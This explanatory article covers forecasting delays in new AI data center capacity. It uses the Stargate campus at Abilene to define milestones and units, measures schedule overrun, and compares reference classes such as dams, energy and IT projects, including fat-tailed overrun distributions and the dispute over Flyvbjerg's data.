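# Forecasting delays in new AI computing capacity when projects share the same bottlenecks

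## How AI computing capacity is built and how its delays are measured

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of chips that train and run AI models. The largest ones need as much electricity as a city. The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates that together they could draw 19.6 gigawatts (GW). Peak demand in New York City is about 11 GW.

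Companies usually announce an AI data center and its opening date long before the site can run anything. Forecasts of AI progress often use those dates, since much of the computing power available in two or three years will come from sites that are still under construction. But opening dates slip, and several sites may be delayed together because they are waiting for the same utility, the same few transformer factories or the same electricians. A better forecast gives each site a range of possible opening dates with a probability for each, and accounts for these shared delays. Making or judging such a forecast requires some knowledge of how companies build these sites and a fixed rule for what counts as late.

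### From land to running chips

The campus at Abilene, Texas, is a convenient site to follow because outsiders have dated the progress of each building. It is the first site of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), Lancium owns the land and develops the substations, and Crusoe leases part of the land and builds the data centers. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Each company's dates usually refer to its own part of the work.

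Developers look for land and power at the same time. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021), local governments approved an 800-acre campus in December 2021. It was to start at 200 megawatts (MW) with room to grow beyond 1 gigawatt (GW), and its intended uses included Bitcoin mining.

The project then needs an agreement with the electric utility, which at Abilene is AEP Texas, according to Baxtel's directory page *Lancium*. A data center this big is a *large load*, a customer whose demand is big enough to need its own grid study. Its request joins an *interconnection queue*, the list of requests waiting for study, agreement or construction. Abilene had a head start on this step. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development* dates the contractor's work on the first 200 MW substation to May 2022,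 two years before anyone cleared ground for the AI buildings.

Transformers and switchgear have a long *lead time*, the time between ordering equipment and receiving it, so developers order them early. In *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein, 2026), the president of Rosendin, the electrical contractor at Abilene, attributed the project's speed to quick city permits and to equipment that was already on site when his electricians needed it. A Rosendin subsidiary also supplied 60% of the electrical infrastructure as modules, which reduced the labor needed on site.

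Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to May 31, 2024. Crews then built the shell, closed the roof, installed rows of chillers outside to remove heat, and wired the halls. Before a building can open, engineers test whether backup power takes over when the main supply fails and whether the cooling works under load. Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025, and Building 1 was fully operational around September 26.

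Typical durations come mostly from two rough trade guides, one by the recruitment firm LVI Associates (2025) and the other, *Data Center Construction Timeline*, by the software vendor Opendock. Epoch AI has a rule of thumb for the time from roof to operation, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range for whole campuses.

| Stage | Typical length | Source | Abilene |
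|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | 2–6 months | LVI Associates | Local approval in December 2021 |
| Utility connection | Alongside fit-out, sometimes 1–3 months more | LVI Associates | Just under 12 months to build and fully energize the 1 GW substation |
| Roof to first operation | About 5 months | Epoch AI | Building 4: about 8 months |
| Testing | 2–4 months | LVI Associates | No separate figure |
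| Planning to end of testing | 18–24 months | Opendock | Building 1: 16 months, counted from land clearing |
| Construction start to 1 GW | 1–3.6 years | Epoch AI | About 2.4 years |

Such figures depend heavily on the starting point. Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing, but almost four years from the local approval that led to the first substation. A new site without a substation is therefore likely to take longer than 16 months.

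Most of these steps overlap. Suppose the shell will be ready in March, the cooling in May and the grid connection in August. The building cannot open before August, even if the contractor finishes the shell two months early. The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the opening date. Because every part must be ready, the chance of opening on time is usually lower than each part's chance of being on time.

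The step that finishes last differs from site to site, and builders work to change it. At Abilene, Mortenson fully energized the 1 GW substation on March 10, 2026, less than a year after starting it, by using three temporary transformers while the permanent ones were still on order. Power was then ahead of the buildings, as Building 6 still had no chillers two weeks later. A finished steel frame is also a poor guide to when a building will start running. Crusoe topped out the eighth building in November 2025 (w.media, *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, 2025), roughly a year before Epoch AI estimates it began running. In New Mexico, by contrast, energy delays led Oracle to invoke the contract clause for events outside a party's control, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*.

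### What "online" means, and in which units

Phase one at Abilene consisted of two buildings. In July 2024, Crusoe (2024) expected to energize it in 2025. *Energization* is the moment when a site first receives enough electric power to run its equipment. On September 30, 2025, Crusoe (2025) reported that phase one had been energized within a year of the June 2024 construction start and was up and running. According to Epoch AI, Building 1 became fully operational only days before that announcement, and Building 2 not until about December 24. The date recorded for phase one coming online could therefore be June, September or December 2025, depending on whether it marks energization, the announcement that the phase was running, or full operation of both buildings.

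Epoch AI warns that some companies call a site "operational" when it starts drawing power and others when its chips start working. A developer's delivery date may also come before full operation. For Vantage, which is building a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, it is the day the company hands a finished building to the tenant, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). For later buildings on that campus, Epoch AI adds six months to the completion date in state filings to allow for installation and testing. Forecasting AI progress requires the date when installed chips start working, so forecasters have to convert the other dates to that one.

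Size causes as much confusion as timing. *Facility power* is everything a site can draw, cooling and lighting included. *IT power* is the part available to the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them through a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data center's facility power is 1.2 times its IT power if one of the biggest cloud companies owns it, and 1.4 times for other owners. At Abilene, it estimates 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power per building, a ratio of about 1.43.

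An *H100 equivalent* (H100e) measures computing power instead of electricity. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that all the chips at a site can perform and divides it by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one Nvidia H100 chip. An Abilene building has 50,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, equal to about 127,000 H100e, or roughly 2.5 per chip.

Comparing IT power with facility power can make a project look delayed when it isn't, or hide a real delay. In September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered 618 MW at Abilene, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, or 75%. The 618 MW is IT power, so comparing it with the campus's advertised 1.2 GW of facility power would wrongly suggest that only about half had been delivered.

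Ranking sites by megawatts can also give a different order from ranking them by computing power. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power on Epoch AI's list, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e of chips. Abilene has 824 MW but 1,019,000 H100e, so a month's delay there holds back more computing power than a month's delay at New Carlisle.

All these figures are approximate. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when the estimate is 100 MW, the true value is usually between 71 and 140 MW. The figures describe capacity, and average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

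### How to measure a delay

A *baseline date* is the promised completion date from which a delay is measured, and the forecaster must set it before the outcome is known. *Schedule overrun* is actual duration divided by planned duration, minus one. A project planned for 24 months that takes 30 has an overrun of 25%.

Phase two at Abilene, the other six buildings, shows why the baseline date must stay fixed. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that construction had begun and that it expected to complete the phase in mid-2026. By May, Crusoe (2025) instead expected the buildings to be "energized in mid-2026", which is a different milestone. A year after the first announcement, Crusoe (2026) expected completion by the end of 2026, and it praised its own record pace without mentioning the earlier date. That same month, Tom's Hardware was still reporting mid-2026.

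Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began running around November 1, 2026. If the original target of "mid-2026" means June 30, phase two was four months late, an overrun of about 26%. It was two months early against the restated target, so a database that keeps only the latest target would record it as early.

The four-month figure is approximate. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI estimated November by comparing photographs. Building 8 in March 2026 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025, and Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to open. Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's opening to late May, which would push Building 8 to late November. Crusoe had also promised finished buildings, while Epoch AI's dates are for when the chips are working, so some of the delay may come from Oracle's installation work. If Crusoe promised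 only to have power on site by mid-2026, the substation provided it more than three months early.

A usable record therefore includes the milestone, the unit, the start date, the promised date and the date of the promise. The start date affects the percentage overrun. Measured from June 2024, when work on the campus began, the same four months are an overrun of about 16%. The record also needs to keep old estimates so that readers can check how accurate they were. For example, Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that in April 2026, after a post by Oracle, the group cut its estimate of the number of buildings running at Abilene from four to two and moved its forecast for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

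A published date also needs checking against others. Bernstein's article gives December 2027 for the first two phases at Abilene, although Oracle delivered most of that capacity in 2026. The date may be a mistake, since the article gives the same month for a third phase, but anyone who used it as a baseline would record Abilene as a year early.

A late project may still deliver some of its capacity on time. The *on-time rate* is the share of projects, or of capacity, scheduled to open in a given period that does open in that period. Epoch AI estimates that two of the six phase-two buildings were running by the end of June 2026. Phase two's on-time rate was therefore zero when counted as one project, but one third when measured by capacity.

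### The statistical terms

Suppose ten finished projects had these delays, in months after their baseline dates: −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 36. A *delay distribution* gives the probabilities of all possible delays, from early completion to never being built. If a new project resembles these ten, the list is a crude delay distribution for it, though it doesn't yet include the chance that the project is never built.

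The *P50* and *P80* are the dates by which a project has a 50% and an 80% chance of being finished. Here they fall 3 and 8 months after the baseline, since at least half the projects had finished by the third month and eight of the ten by the eighth. The P50 delay of 3 months is also the *median*, or middle value. The *mean* is the total delay divided by the ten projects, which is 7 months. The median is useful for planning one typical site, but the total delay across many sites depends on the mean.

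The gap between mean and median comes mostly from the project that was 36 months late. A distribution of delays has a *fat tail* when extreme delays are much more common than a normal curve, or bell curve, would predict. A normal curve fitted to the other nine projects would predict a 36-month delay less than once in a hundred billion projects. If such a delay occurs once in ten projects, or even once in a hundred, the normal curve is the wrong model, and a forecast based on it will greatly understate the chance of extreme delays.

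*Pairwise correlation*, written ρ, measures how strongly the delays of two projects move together. Suppose two sites each have a 30% chance of being late. If nothing connects them and ρ is 0, the chance that both are late is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they depend on the same transformer supplier and ρ for being late is 0.5, the chance is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 20%. The expected number of late sites is 0.6 in both cases, but the chance that both are late is about twice as high in the second. A condition that affects many projects at once, such as a transformer shortage, is called a *common factor*.

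### Unfinished and cancelled projects

If the forecaster collects data on the ten projects 12 months after their baseline dates, two will still be unfinished. Their final delays are unknown, so it is better to enter both as "at least 12 months late", which statisticians call censoring. The P50 and P80 are then 3 and 8 months, the same as in the complete data. Leaving the two projects out would lower the P80 from 8 months to 5 and the mean from 7 months to 2.6. A cancelled project is entered as never finished, which leaves the mean without a finite value. This is one reason to forecast with P50 and P80.

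Published build times often come from filtered samples. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from a company that sells satellite monitoring, leaves extreme delays out of its medians and covers only construction that has begun. SynMax also reports that nearly 600 US projects were once said to be opening in 2026, and that about 200 now look likely to do so. Epoch AI lists planned sites only after construction starts, and only if it sees a significant chance of completion. A median from either source describes projects that have already passed several hurdles, so it is too optimistic for a site that has only been announced.

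Whether a project counts as cancelled can depend on whose capacity is being forecast. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft then took an adjacent 900 MW site from Crusoe, where the first building is due to receive power in mid-2027. The expansion is a cancellation in a forecast of OpenAI's computing power, but much of the capacity may still be built for Microsoft and add to the world total. A forecast of that total would count this capacity twice if it included both the cancelled plan and its replacement.

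### The order of work

A forecast of new computing capacity can then proceed in six steps.

1. Choose a record of past overruns. The forecaster needs a *reference class*, a group of finished projects similar enough to the planned one for their results to be used in forecasting it. Few gigawatt-scale data centers have been finished, so the record may have to come from other kinds of large construction.
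2. Test whether that record fits data centers, using sites such as Abilene whose original promises are still on file.
3. Decide which announced projects to count, with what probability each, and in which unit.
4. Estimate the waits that projects share, for grid connections, local approval, equipment and labor. If the overrun record already includes such waits, adding them again in full would count them twice.
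5. Combine the projects into one distribution of total capacity, with the common factors moving many delays at once.
6. Update the distribution as roofs close, substations come on and companies report deliveries, and score the old forecasts against the baseline dates fixed at the start.

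## Choosing an overrun record to forecast from

The second phase at Abilene opened about 26% behind its original schedule, but one project isn't enough to estimate a P80. Dams, power plants, railways and software projects have much longer records than large data centers, and *reference class forecasting* is an established method for using those records. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing a record is harder because the best-known ones measure cost rather than time and use different starting points in a project's life.

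### The outside view

The method comes from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979. A planner who takes the *inside view* imagines how the tasks ahead will go, while one who takes the *outside view* ignores those details and asks how similar projects turned out.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished, and that the others had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The expert had known this record when he wrote down his own estimate, but he hadn't used it.

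Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a reference class. It must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for its projects to resemble the new one.
2. Calculate the overrun of every finished project in the class and sort the results into a distribution.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. By default it counts as an ordinary member. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller correction only if its managers can show that they estimate significantly better than the managers in the class did.
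4. Find the overruns that 50% and 80% of the projects stayed within, and add them to the plan. The results are the P50 and the P80.

The first practical use was in British transport. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* guidance told officials to use data from past projects to correct their estimates of cost, benefits and duration. The Department for Transport then hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI. Their 2004 guidance, *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, gave percentages to add to a project's capital cost.

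| Project type | Finished projects | Added cost at P50 | Added cost at P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

In October 2004, the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail percentages to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup's P50 was £357 million and its P80 was £400 million. Arup thought even these might be too low, because the percentages describe projects when the decision to build is made, and the tram line was at a much earlier stage. The same problem arises when a developer announces an opening date for a data center before securing power.

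Flyvbjerg recommends the P50 for an investor with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. That advice is less useful for forecasting total computing capacity, because early finishes rarely make up for long delays. It is even less useful when a shortage delays many sites at once.

### Cost records and schedule records

Flyvbjerg has since built a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. The mean cost overrun is 62%, and 91.5% of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of his 2023 book with Dan Gardner. Average cost overruns differ greatly by project type. Solar farms had the smallest, followed by transmission lines, wind farms and fossil-fuel plants, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*.

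In 2014, Benjamin Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent published a separate record of 401 electricity projects, including dams, reactors, wind and solar farms, fossil-fuel plants and transmission lines. They reported a mean cost overrun of 66.3%. Sovacool and Hanee Ryu published a larger study of 662 energy projects in 2025. According to Power Magazine, the average cost overrun in that study was 40.6%.

None of these cost overrun percentages should be used to forecast delay, because cost and schedule overruns can differ widely. *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems* (Greig, Techau and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean cost overrun of 84% and a mean schedule overrun of 51% for energy projects. Without nuclear plants, the means were 17% for cost and 39% for schedule. A forecaster who used the 17% figure to predict delays in the non-nuclear projects would underestimate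 the mean schedule overrun by more than half.

For individual dams, too, *Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) reports a correlation of only 0.17 between cost and schedule overruns, after transforming both to reduce the influence of extreme values. A dam that went far over budget was therefore only slightly more likely than others to be very late.

News reports sometimes confuse cost overruns with delays. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) states that energy projects take 40% longer than planned. Hurley's account, published by the Boston University institute where Sovacool and Ryu did the study, gives 40% as the cost overrun and almost two years as the average delay.

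The records that do cover time are fewer, and they use different measures.

| Record | Projects | Schedule result | Measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dams (Ansar and colleagues) | 239 | Mean overrun 44%, median 27% | Approval by financiers and decision makers |
| Energy projects (Greig and colleagues) | 401 | Mean overrun 51% | Final investment decision |
| The same without nuclear (Greig and colleagues) | Fewer than 401 | Mean overrun 39% | Final investment decision |
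| Nuclear plants (pv magazine) | Part of a set of 662 | Mean delay 35 months | Not stated |
| Hydroelectric plants (pv magazine) | Part of the same set | Mean delay 27 months | Not stated |
| Geothermal plants (pv magazine) | Part of the same set | Mean delay 11 months | Not stated |
| Solar farms and transmission lines (pv magazine) | Part of the same set | Often early; about 1 month when late | Not stated |
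| Gas plants (Hurley) | Part of the same set | Late on average, no figure given | Not stated |

Greig and colleagues drew the table's 401 projects with schedule data from a collection of more than 1,100 clean-energy and industrial projects, completed between 1980 and 2023. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent studied a different set of 401 projects, which goes back to 1936. They also examined delays, in *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, but the 66.3% that others usually quote from their work is about cost.

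Forecasters need to convert a delay in months to a percentage of the planned duration before applying it to a data center. Nuclear plants take many years to build, so adding their 35-month delay to a 24-month plan would imply an overrun of almost 150%. Percentages are easier to compare across projects of different lengths, but they are still imperfect. Dams in Ansar and colleagues' sample were planned to take about six years on average, and the correlations in the study imply that dams with shorter plans overran by a somewhat larger percentage. Dam percentages could therefore be slightly too low for a two-year project.

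Greig and colleagues attribute the short delays of solar farms to modular equipment, standard designs and site work that resembles manufacturing. Data center builders have adopted some of this, as with the electrical modules at Abilene. But a large campus also needs a substation, cooling and often its own generators, and it can't open until all of them work. The short delays of solar farms are therefore a poor default for forecasting a whole campus, though they may suit its repetitive parts.

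The good record of transmission lines, an average delay of about a month, also needs careful use because it covers only construction. A data center may wait years before a utility starts building, and the average doesn't help forecast that wait.

Schedule overruns also vary by location, averaging 27% for dams in North America and 83% for those in South Asia. A forecast for a site in Texas could draw on the North American dams alone, but the sample includes only about 40 of them. Narrowing the class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them, so the upper percentiles become less reliable. Ansar and colleagues found no improvement in schedule estimates over the seven decades they covered, which is some reason to keep older projects in the class.

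Britain's Department for Transport now has records better suited to this purpose. It commissioned Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Flyvbjerg owns, to extend the 2004 work to schedules and to earlier stages of approval, as described in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. The resulting curves still describe transport projects, but the department publishes them in a workbook, so a forecaster can look up percentiles instead of fitting a curve to a mean and a median.

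### What a fat tail does to the average

A forecaster can learn little about the worst cases from the median and the P80. Forecasting those cases requires knowing how quickly extreme overruns become rarer as they get larger. If extreme overruns follow a *power law*, they become rarer so slowly that a few projects can dominate the average.

Let *x* be the actual cost or duration divided by the planned one, so that *x* = 2 means twice the plan. A power law describes the projects above some threshold *x₀*. Its probability density is:

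f(x) = ((α − 1) / x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−α), for x > x₀

The exponent α controls the tail, and a lower α means a fatter one. Among projects above the threshold, the share that exceeds any larger value *x* is:

P(X > x) = (x / x₀)^(−(α − 1))

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, fitted this formula to the costs of 4,677 IT projects. The median project came in on budget, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate. One project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. The best fit had a threshold of 2.0 and an exponent of 2.3. The formula therefore predicts that 10^(−1.3), or about 5%, of the projects that at least doubled in cost would cost more than 20 times their estimates.

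The exponent α also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. The mean is the sum of all values of *x*, each weighted by its probability density. If α is 2 or less, large values don't become rare quickly enough for this sum to converge, so the mean is infinite. The variance depends on *x* squared, which gives large values more weight, so it is finite only if α is above 3.

| Exponent | Mean | Variance | What happens as more projects enter the record |
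|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Finite | Finite | The average and the spread both settle down |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Finite | Infinite | The average settles slowly, and the measured spread keeps growing |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Infinite | Infinite | New extremes keep pushing the average up |

With a power-law exponent of 2.3, IT cost overruns have a finite mean but infinite variance. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues moved the threshold to values between about 7 and 19 times the budget, the tail was fatter, with an exponent below 2, so even the mean was infinite.

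Those results are for cost. For schedule, the same authors had data on 962 projects and found a threshold of 1.08 and an exponent of 3.3. With that exponent, the mean and variance are both finite, and only about 0.5% of late projects would exceed ten times the threshold, compared with 5% for cost. Ansar and colleagues also found a thinner tail for schedule than for cost in the dams they studied.

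The evidence for a power law is weaker for schedules than for costs. A power law fitted the cost data clearly better than a lognormal, a skewed distribution in which the logarithm of *x* follows a normal curve. For schedules, the authors report only that a statistical test couldn't reject the power law. They also cite an earlier study by Little of 106 software projects at one company, which found that schedule overruns followed a lognormal. The estimated exponent of 3.3 is also close to 3, the value at which the variance becomes infinite, so if the estimate is even modestly too high, the true variance could be infinite.

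Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the fat tail comes from dependence between the parts of a system. They simulated an IT project with 300 components, gave one component a random overrun and passed that overrun on to every component that depended on the first. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.5. The simulation included two components that many others depended on, so it shows that dependence can produce a fat tail, but not that it does so in real projects.

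The parts of a data center also depend on one another. But if a late transformer delays four halls by six months, the campus is six months late, while the extra costs of all four halls add up. This could be one reason why schedule overruns have thinner tails than cost overruns.

### A 24-month plan under two reference classes

Suppose a developer starts construction on January 1, 2027, and promises to finish in 24 months. The P50 and P80 are easy to estimate from two of the records above, but both calculations need an assumption.

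Large dams are the first class. Their median duration was 1.27 times the plan and their mean 1.44 times. If the ratios follow a lognormal, these two numbers fix the whole distribution. Its spread, σ, is:

σ = √(2 × ln(1.44 / 1.27)) ≈ 0.50

The P50 is 24 × 1.27, or about 30 months. In a normal curve, 80% of values fall below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the P80 is 24 × 1.27 × e^(0.84 × 0.50), or about 46 months.

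For the second class, IT projects, the forecaster uses the schedule power law, which covers only projects that overran by more than 8%. Suppose that half of all IT projects did, which is a guess based on the cost data, where overruns and underruns were about equally common. The P50 is then 24 × 1.08, or about 26 months. The P80 is the duration that 20% of all projects exceed, or 40% of those that overran by more than 8%, so it is 24 × 1.08 × 0.4^(−1/2.3), or about 39 months.

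| Reference class | P50 | P80 | P95 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dams | 30 months (July 2029) | 46 months (November 2030) | 70 months | 98 months |
| IT projects | 26 months (end of February 2029) | 39 months (March 2030) | 71 months | 142 months |

IT projects look safer than dams at the P50 and P80. The two are almost equal at the P95, and at the P99 the IT project takes nearly four years longer. Someone forecasting next year's capacity can mostly ignore that difference, but it matters more for a mean delay, which depends on the extremes.

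The dam figures come from a fitted curve and are less precise than they look. The fit implies that 32% of dams finished on time or early, whereas only about 20% did. Its P80 seems more reliable, because fitting the curve to the mean and the published standard deviation of 0.7, instead of the mean and median, also gives about 46 months. The P95 and P99 depend much more on the choice of curve and are best read as illustrations.

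Neither class is an obvious match for a data center. Energy projects other than nuclear plants are probably closer, since they need much of the same electrical equipment and many also need a grid connection. Combining Greig and colleagues' mean overrun of 39% with the spread of the dams' overruns gives a P50 of about 29 months and a P80 of about 45. Using the dams' spread is a guess, but the result is so close to the figures for dams that a P50 near 30 months and a P80 near 45 make a reasonable starting point, before any evidence from data centers themselves. If data centers behaved like solar farms, a late one would open around month 25.

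All these dates assume that the developer finishes the project. Greig and colleagues include only projects that were financed and built, and the IT record leaves out terminated ones. In Kahneman's curriculum example, 40% of the comparable teams gave up. Suppose the data center has a 10% chance of never opening. For an overall probability of 80%, the forecaster needs the date by which 89% of *completed* projects finish, because 0.8 / 0.9 is 0.89. On the dam curve, this moves the P80 from 46 months to 56, but the P50 only from 30 to 33. A small risk of cancellation can therefore delay the P80 more than switching reference classes does.

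### The dispute over the overrun data

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Alexander Budzier of Oxford co-wrote the dam, IT and energy papers, and Flyvbjerg co-wrote the first two. Agreement among these papers is weaker confirmation than agreement among three unconnected teams, so it matters whether the papers' methods are sound.

In 2018, the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's work, especially a 2002 study of cost overruns in 258 transport projects. They called its findings "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors responded in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), which quotes the criticisms at length. The argument is about cost, but most of it applies to delays too.

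The two sides disagree first about the baseline. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure overruns from the budget in the construction contract, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the decision to build, which usually comes earlier and produces larger overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contract budget is suitable for judging a contractor, and the earlier one for judging whether decision makers had good information. This is convincing, and it means a project has no single correct overrun percentage.

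The overrun record has to measure delays from dates set at the same stage of a project as the promised date being forecast. Greig and colleagues' 39% overrun suits a date that a developer gives when it commits the money. The overrun is probably larger for a date that a company announces in a press release before it has land, permits or power, and probably smaller for one that a contractor gives after construction has begun, as Crusoe did for phase two at Abilene.

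Sampling is a more serious problem. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the 258 projects don't represent all transport projects and the sample should have had 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that the sample isn't representative and note that the original study said so. They argue that the bias makes overruns look too small, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of badly run ones have reasons to withhold their data. They add that later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects confirmed the original results.

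Their rebuttal of the critics' evidence is strong. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited an Australian study by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, in which most projects finished close to their announced costs. But the study excluded 56 of the 542 projects in its main dataset because their overruns were too large, and large overruns are what the dispute is about. Of the 51 projects for which the study collected its own data, 65% went over budget. Love's own earlier study found overruns in 55 of 58 projects, even when measured from the contract.

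The reply is less convincing on sample size. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that any sample is big enough once the results are statistically significant. Significance can show that overruns exist, but a forecaster needs to know how large they are, especially at the P80. In the 2004 guidance, only about seven of the 34 bridges and tunnels lie above the P80, so two or three unusual projects could shift it noticeably. The bias could also run in the opposite direction to the one they describe, if expensive failures attract audits and leave more documents than successful projects.

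The third disagreement is about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame changes in a project's scope and the complexity of large projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the root cause is that planners keep underestimating such problems, either from honest optimism or because a low estimate helps to win approval. They support the second explanation with interviews in which planners admitted to altering forecasts under pressure. They also argue that honest errors would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, whereas 86% of the transport projects went over budget.

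Frequent delays alone don't prove that planners are biased. A project can finish only a little early but many years late, so durations are skewed. A planner who honestly gives the *most likely* duration will therefore be late more than half the time. On the dam curve above, the most likely duration is 99% of the planned duration, even though most dams were late. That curve understates how many dams were late, so it doesn't rule out optimism among the planners.

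Whether an old overrun record applies to AI projects depends on what caused the delays. If optimism and competition for funding caused most of them, the old percentages should apply to AI companies whenever they have similar motives to promise early dates. If changes of plan and shortages caused most of them, the percentages depend on the conditions of the time, and a record of dams built between 1934 and 2007 doesn't reflect the transformer market of 2026. Both probably contribute, so a forecaster should be ready to adjust the percentages when supply conditions are unusual.

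The debate continued after 2018 and moved away from the original data. *The C-BA method* (Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between the *planning fallacy*, which is Flyvbjerg's explanation, and the *hiding hand*, the idea that ignorance of future difficulties can help by getting worthwhile projects started. It reports evidence for both. The hiding hand concerns whether a late project was worth building and gives no reason to expect it on time, so it hardly affects a forecast of opening dates.

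Other criticisms in their review are more relevant. A case study by Themsen found that experts brought their own biases to the choice of reference class. Zani and colleagues found that the method did worse than every alternative they tested when the class was too general. Ika and colleagues doubt that past frequencies can capture the unknowns in very large projects. That doubt applies to gigawatt campuses, which have almost no predecessors.

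Even the critics' own data show more overruns than underruns, so these objections don't change the direction of the correction. Its size is much less certain. A forecaster can choose the reference class before looking at its results, to avoid picking one for its convenient answer, and then repeat the calculation with a second class. For the 24-month plan, the dams and the IT projects give P80 dates eight months apart, which is a better indication of the uncertainty than the decimal places in either record.

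## Testing whether the record fits data centers

Delays in energy projects and dams suggest that a 24-month plan has a P50 near 30 months and a P80 near 45. Those numbers apply to a data center only if data centers slip for similar reasons and by similar amounts. There is some direct evidence about the amounts, but most of it comes from companies that sell scheduling software.

### Why data centers might overrun like other projects

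Data center developers, like other planners, have a motive to promise early dates because, as Flyvbjerg argues in KHL's *Megaprojects*, a plan that looks good on paper helps win funding. They also compete for tenants. Atif Ansar, who led the study of large dams and co-founded the scheduling software company Foresight, said in Telecom Ramblings' *Industry Spotlight* (2025) that a developer may offer a tenant an aggressive deadline to win the business and then depend on the construction team to meet it.

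The largest sites are also the first of their size. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site in two years will have about five times the IT power of today's largest, so its builders will have no finished site of that size to plan from.

Many trades work in the same rooms of a data center. The law firm Fenwick Elliott's *Delay Claims in Data Centre Construction* describes how a late handover from the civil engineering crew delays wall panels, ceilings and cable supports, then forces electrical, mechanical and communications contractors to work around one another. Final inspections and tests also take unusually long because so many machines and companies are involved.

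Finally, data centers depend on utilities, and developers are often too optimistic about how soon they will be connected. Building Engineer's *Data centre delays* covers a study by the grid specialist Roadnight Taylor of 50 leading UK data center developers, investors and operators. Half expected a grid connection within one to two years, but connections take three to eight.

### Why data centers might do better

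A dam is usually a single structure on unfamiliar ground, while a data center campus repeats the same hall many times, so builders can fix in later buildings what went wrong in the first. Ansar himself says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that because the projects are similar, a company can work out one prototype schedule carefully and reuse it.

SynMax used satellite records to examine 138 US projects scheduled to open in 2025, totaling 9 GW, and found that the median build was five months shorter than in its older data. It attributes this partly to standard modular designs and advises planners to stop adding time for large sites. The evidence for that advice is thin. Hyperscale campuses made up 94% of the sample, so if that is a share of projects rather than capacity, there were only about eight smaller facilities to compare them with. The average project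 was 65 MW, far smaller than the gigawatt campuses that matter most for AI.

Meta's 11 projects in SynMax's sample took longer to build than the industry average, even though experience should also help the few companies that order data centers year after year.

Dams with shorter planned schedules overran by a slightly larger percentage than those with longer ones. This weakens the argument that short builds should overrun less because they leave less time for laws, prices or owners to change.

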